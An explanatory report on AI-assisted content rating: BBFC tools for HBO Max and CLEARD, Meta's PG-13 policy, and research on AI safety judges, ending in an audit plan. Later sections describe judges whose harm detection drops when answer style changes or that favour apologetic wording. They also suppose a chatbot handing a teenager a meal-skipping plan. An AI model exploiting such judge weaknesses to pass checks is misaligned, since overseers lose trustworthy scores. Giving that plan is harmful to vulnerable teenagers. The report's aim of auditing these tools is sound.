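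Both kinds of decision go into a public database that shows the source of each. This helps researchers, but few parents will guess that "External API" means a classification tool. Anyone can complain that a rating is too high or too low, or that the consumer advice is wrong. Australian Classification handles complaints about tools and accredited classifiers but sends complaints about television broadcasters' ratings back to the broadcaster.

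The Australian system mostly finds errors after viewers have seen the rating. Germany checks earlier, because a state representative has to approve each result from the FSK's questionnaire, which is now the most common route to a German rating. How many errors the representative catches depends on whether they watch the film or only read the answers. Someone who only reads the answers can spot a strange combination of them, but not a fight that the coder forgot to mention.

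### Scanning the HBO Max catalogue

HBO Max launched in Britain on 26 March 2026 with a BBFC rating on every title. To rate them all, the BBFC for the first time used AI to help classify films and series. Roseveare (2026), in *BBFC deploys AI tool to classify HBO Max library*, reports that the tool flagged issues such as violence, nudity and language. Compliance Officers reviewed the flagged issues, set the ratings and wrote the content advice.

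The work took six months, and the BBFC estimates that the same amount of material would previously have taken 1,570 officer working days. These figures are hard to compare because one is a length of time and the other an amount of labour. Six months is about 125 working days, so 13 officers using the old method could also have finished in six months.

The real saving depends on how many days the officers spent working with the tool, which the BBFC doesn't report. When the BBFC announced the project in 2023, early prototype tests suggested a possible saving of 60%. If that held for HBO Max, officers still spent about 630 days on the catalogue, equivalent to five people working for six months. It also isn't clear how much of the catalogue was new to them, because the agreement let the BBFC supply ratings it had already given.

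The main risk is that the tool fails to flag a scene it should have, because an officer may then never see it. Officers could also watch the unflagged parts, but that would use up much of the time saved. A harmless scene flagged by mistake takes an officer only a minute to watch and dismiss.

The tool might flag mild swearing and a bar scuffle in a courtroom drama but miss a scene in which a witness quietly describes a rape, because nothing violent happens on screen. The officers would then review every flag and agree on a 12. They would have chosen a 15 if they had heard the witness, but their notes would contain no sign of the mistake.

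A film with thirty F-words will get the same rating if the tool finds only 27, but missing the scenes that decide the rating is dangerous. If a film has three such scenes and the tool misses each one 5% of the time, independently, it will miss all three in only one film in 8,000. But if all three show a husband's quiet threats, a tool that doesn't recognise these as abuse will probably miss them all.

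The published figures don't show how often this happens. The 2023 prototype identified content issues with 80% accuracy, but the BBFC didn't say how many of the errors were misses and how many were false alarms. The tool has probably improved since then. Broadcast reports that the BBFC tested the technology on its nine main content issues before using it, but neither Broadcast nor the BBFC's announcements give a miss rate.

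The BBFC says it doesn't train the AI on HBO Max's films and series. This protects the service's copyright but also means that a scene the AI missed can't become a training example.

HBO Max is due to start rating its own new releases, as Netflix and Prime Video do. The BBFC is also developing a scanner called Mira, which records how strong each issue is and when it occurs. It received a government grant of £988,856 to turn Mira into a product for other companies, in a project due to end on 30 September 2026. The BBFC also wants Mira to cover social media videos. There are far too many of these for officers to review every flag, so the miss rate would matter even more.

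### One viewing for several countries

A film on a global streaming service may need a dozen national ratings, which could mean examiners in a dozen countries watching it. With CLEARD, another BBFC tool, only one person needs to watch the film and record what it contains. Software then uses that record to work out a rating for each country, according to the BBFC (2025).

In 2023 the BBFC described what seems to be an early version. The AI learned how the issues British officers record correspond to those that matter in other countries, and built a list of rules for each country. Under these rules, five F-words might lead to an R rating in the United States and a pictogram in the Netherlands.

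This works only if the first viewer records everything that matters in any of the countries. Suppose a family in a film gives a 12-year-old a glass of wine at dinner. A British officer might not think it worth recording, while another country's board might give the film a higher rating because of it. The British rating would then be right and the other country's wrong. If the officer overlooked a stabbing, every country's rating could be wrong.

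Rules learned from past ratings can also go out of date. A system trained on British ratings from before May 2024 would be too lenient about long sex scenes in films rated 12, because the BBFC has since tightened its guidelines. The BBFC plans to keep updating the learned rules, but it will have few new ratings to learn from just after a board changes its standard.

CLEARD's ratings are only for streaming and other digital releases. It can't offer ratings in a country that requires official approval until it has that approval. In June 2025 the FSK was still seeking accreditation from the German federal authorities, according to the BBFC (2025). The British pilot was due to run until the end of that year.

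The BBFC's *International Ratings Pilot Terms and Conditions* also let companies get free ratings for some additional countries. Companies couldn't use these ratings on released titles, because the purpose was to test their accuracy. This is a sensible way to test software, since a wrong rating can't mislead parents.

The BBFC plans to spend any revenue from CLEARD on its statutory work, which could lower the fees film companies pay. But this gives the board a financial interest in a tool whose accuracy it helps to judge, so someone else should check the results.

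### Meta and the PG-13 label

In October 2025 Meta announced that PG-13 ratings would guide what teenagers see on Instagram. The policy also covered Meta's AI systems, whose replies to teenagers shouldn't feel out of place in a PG-13 film. The Motion Picture Association, which owns the PG-13 trademark, objected the same day and sent a cease-and-desist letter two weeks later.

The Motion Picture Association argued that the PG-13 rating couldn't guide Meta because Meta didn't follow the process behind it (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'*). CARA's raters are parents who watch whole films, while Meta seemed to rely heavily on AI and other automation. Meta replied that it had never meant to suggest a partnership and wanted to use a standard parents already knew.

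Meta softened its wording in December. Under an agreement with the Motion Picture Association announced on 31 March 2026, it will refer to PG-13 much less and add a disclaimer that the association doesn't rate or endorse anything on Instagram, according to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). Meta isn't changing the content settings themselves.

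Meta had also invited thousands of parents around the world to judge real posts, and it used their more than 3 million ratings to refine its rules, according to its *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025). In September 2025 it asked American and British parents about posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers. Most parents considered fewer than 2% of the posts inappropriate.

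Even with that result, a teenager who scrolls through 300 posts a day could see up to six that most parents would object to. A post that 45% of parents would hide also counts as acceptable, though CARA's standard follows the majority too.

The association went too far in arguing that automated systems can't be guided by PG-13. Software can apply a published rule, and Meta could check the results by asking a panel of parents to judge the same posts. A better objection is that PG-13 describes a whole film. One F-word in two hours is normal at PG-13, but one in every 20-second clip would add up to 360 in two hours. Meta avoids this problem by hiding or not recommending posts with strong language, but that is a different rule from CARA's.

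Film ratings are an even worse fit for AI replies, because a standard for what teenagers watch doesn't settle what an AI should advise them to do. A PG-13 film can show a girl skipping meals to fit into a dress, and show what it does to her. A chatbot could give a 14-year-old a week's plan for skipping meals in language that no film examiner would object to.

### How well AI judges apply a written policy

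AI developers can now give an AI judge the policy itself. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an open model from OpenAI that reads a policy and a piece of content, reasons about them and gives a verdict. A developer that revises its policy can give the model the new text without first collecting thousands of new labels.

OpenAI tested the model on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The larger version succeeded about 46% of the time. Accuracy on a single policy can be much higher than that. If each item involved five policies and the errors were independent, a judge that was right 86% of the time on each would get about the same score (0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47).

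The model is also slow and expensive to run on everything, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content needs a closer look. This creates the same risk as the HBO Max project, because the slower model never checks what the classifiers miss.

In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), Adi Levi, Or Levi and colleagues tested AI models and trained people on a task closer to film classification: checking 1,500 videos for material that advertisers want to avoid, such as violence and drugs. On a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both misses and false alarms, the best models scored 0.91 and the people 0.98. The human reviews cost $974, while those by the cheapest models cost less than $30.

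A company with millions of videos may reasonably accept that loss of accuracy. A film board has less reason to, because it rates far fewer titles and families rely on each rating for years. Newer models may have reduced the loss.

Average accuracy can hide biases that people wouldn't share. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Hongyu Chen and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 language models as judges of which of two answers was safer. Apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. Larger models weren't consistently less affected. Combining several models' verdicts helped, but even the best combination was still sensitive to such wording.

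*Know Thy Judge* (2025), by Francisco Eiras, Eliott Zemour and colleagues, found a similar weakness in judges that look for harmful answers. When only the style of the answers changed, the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. A developer who tests a judge on plain paragraphs and then trains a model that writes like a novelist might not notice that the judge has become much worse at spotting harm.

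### What still goes to people

A developer can reduce these errors by letting the judge decide only when it is confident. Jaehun Jung, Faeze Brahman and Yejin Choi describe one such system in *Trust or Escalate* (2025). The system has a model judge each pair of answers as several imaginary raters would, and treats their agreement as a sign of confidence. It then uses pairs that people have already judged to find how confident the model must be to agree with people at a chosen rate, such as 80%.

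If a cheap model's confidence is too low, the case goes to a stronger one. If that model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. On one set of chatbot answers, the system decided almost 80% of the cases while keeping agreement with people above 80%. That would leave about one case in five for people to judge.

Those cases would include many of the most contested ones. When people are evenly split over whether a model should write a letter for a woman who is cutting off contact with her mother, no judge can agree with 80% of them. Such a case should go to whoever sets the policy.

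Large platforms already leave much less to people. TikTok said in 2025 that automation identified and took down more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. This figure doesn't show how well the automation works, because it leaves out harmful videos that neither software nor people noticed.

### An audit plan

Suppose a board lets a streaming service rate 5,000 titles a year with software. It could check the ratings like this:

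| Check | Titles a year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners watch random titles in full, without seeing the software's flags or rating | 400 | How many ratings are too high or too low, and how many important scenes the software missed |
| A second pair of examiners watches some of the same titles | 100 | How often examiners agree with each other |
| Examiners watch extra random titles from a risky group, such as cartoons for young children | 150 per group | Whether a good average hides a weak spot |
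| Examiners watch titles that drew complaints or that the software was unsure about | All of them | Which individual ratings need correcting |
| The software rates old titles again after every update | 200 | Whether the update changed the standard |

An audit of 400 random titles has a margin of error of about three percentage points if 90% of the ratings are correct. The margin would be about the same for a service that rated 50,000 titles, so the audit doesn't have to grow with the catalogue. If 12 of the 400 ratings are too low, the share of all the service's ratings that are too low is probably between 1.6% and 5.2%, a much narrower range than the Australian check of 66 titles could give.

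Ratings that draw complaints or come from uncertain cases are more likely to be wrong, so the board should keep their results separate from those of the random sample.

Examiners need to watch whole titles because spot checks of unflagged scenes reveal little about what the software missed. Suppose the software scans 10,000 scenes and flags 600, of which 475 matter. An examiner checks 300 of the other 9,400 at random and finds nothing wrong. Up to 1% of the unflagged scenes, or 94, could still matter. The software might then have missed 94 of the 569 scenes it should have flagged, or about one in six.

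If the examiners watch the 400 titles in full, they might find 300 scenes that decide a rating. If the software flagged 294 of them, its measured miss rate is 2% and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%, which is precise enough to publish.

Pairs of examiners watching five one-hour titles a day would need 200 officer days for the first two checks, about an eighth of the 1,570 days the BBFC estimated for the HBO Max catalogue.

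The board should also decide in advance what it will do about errors, because a board that depends on the software may be tempted to explain away a bad result. It could correct a single wrong rating within days and search for similar titles. If more than 5% of the ratings in the random sample or in any risky group were too low, people could take over rating the affected titles until the software passed a new random check.

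An AI developer can use much the same plan for a judge that scores a model's answers. Reading answers is much quicker than watching films. Raters who don't know the judge's verdicts could check 1,000 random answers, which would reduce the margin of error to about two points. They should read both answers the judge passed and answers it rejected.

The developer should add a test for biases like those Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found. It could take 200 answers, add an apology to a copy of each and have the judge score both versions. If the copies score higher, the developer should fix the judge before using it for training.
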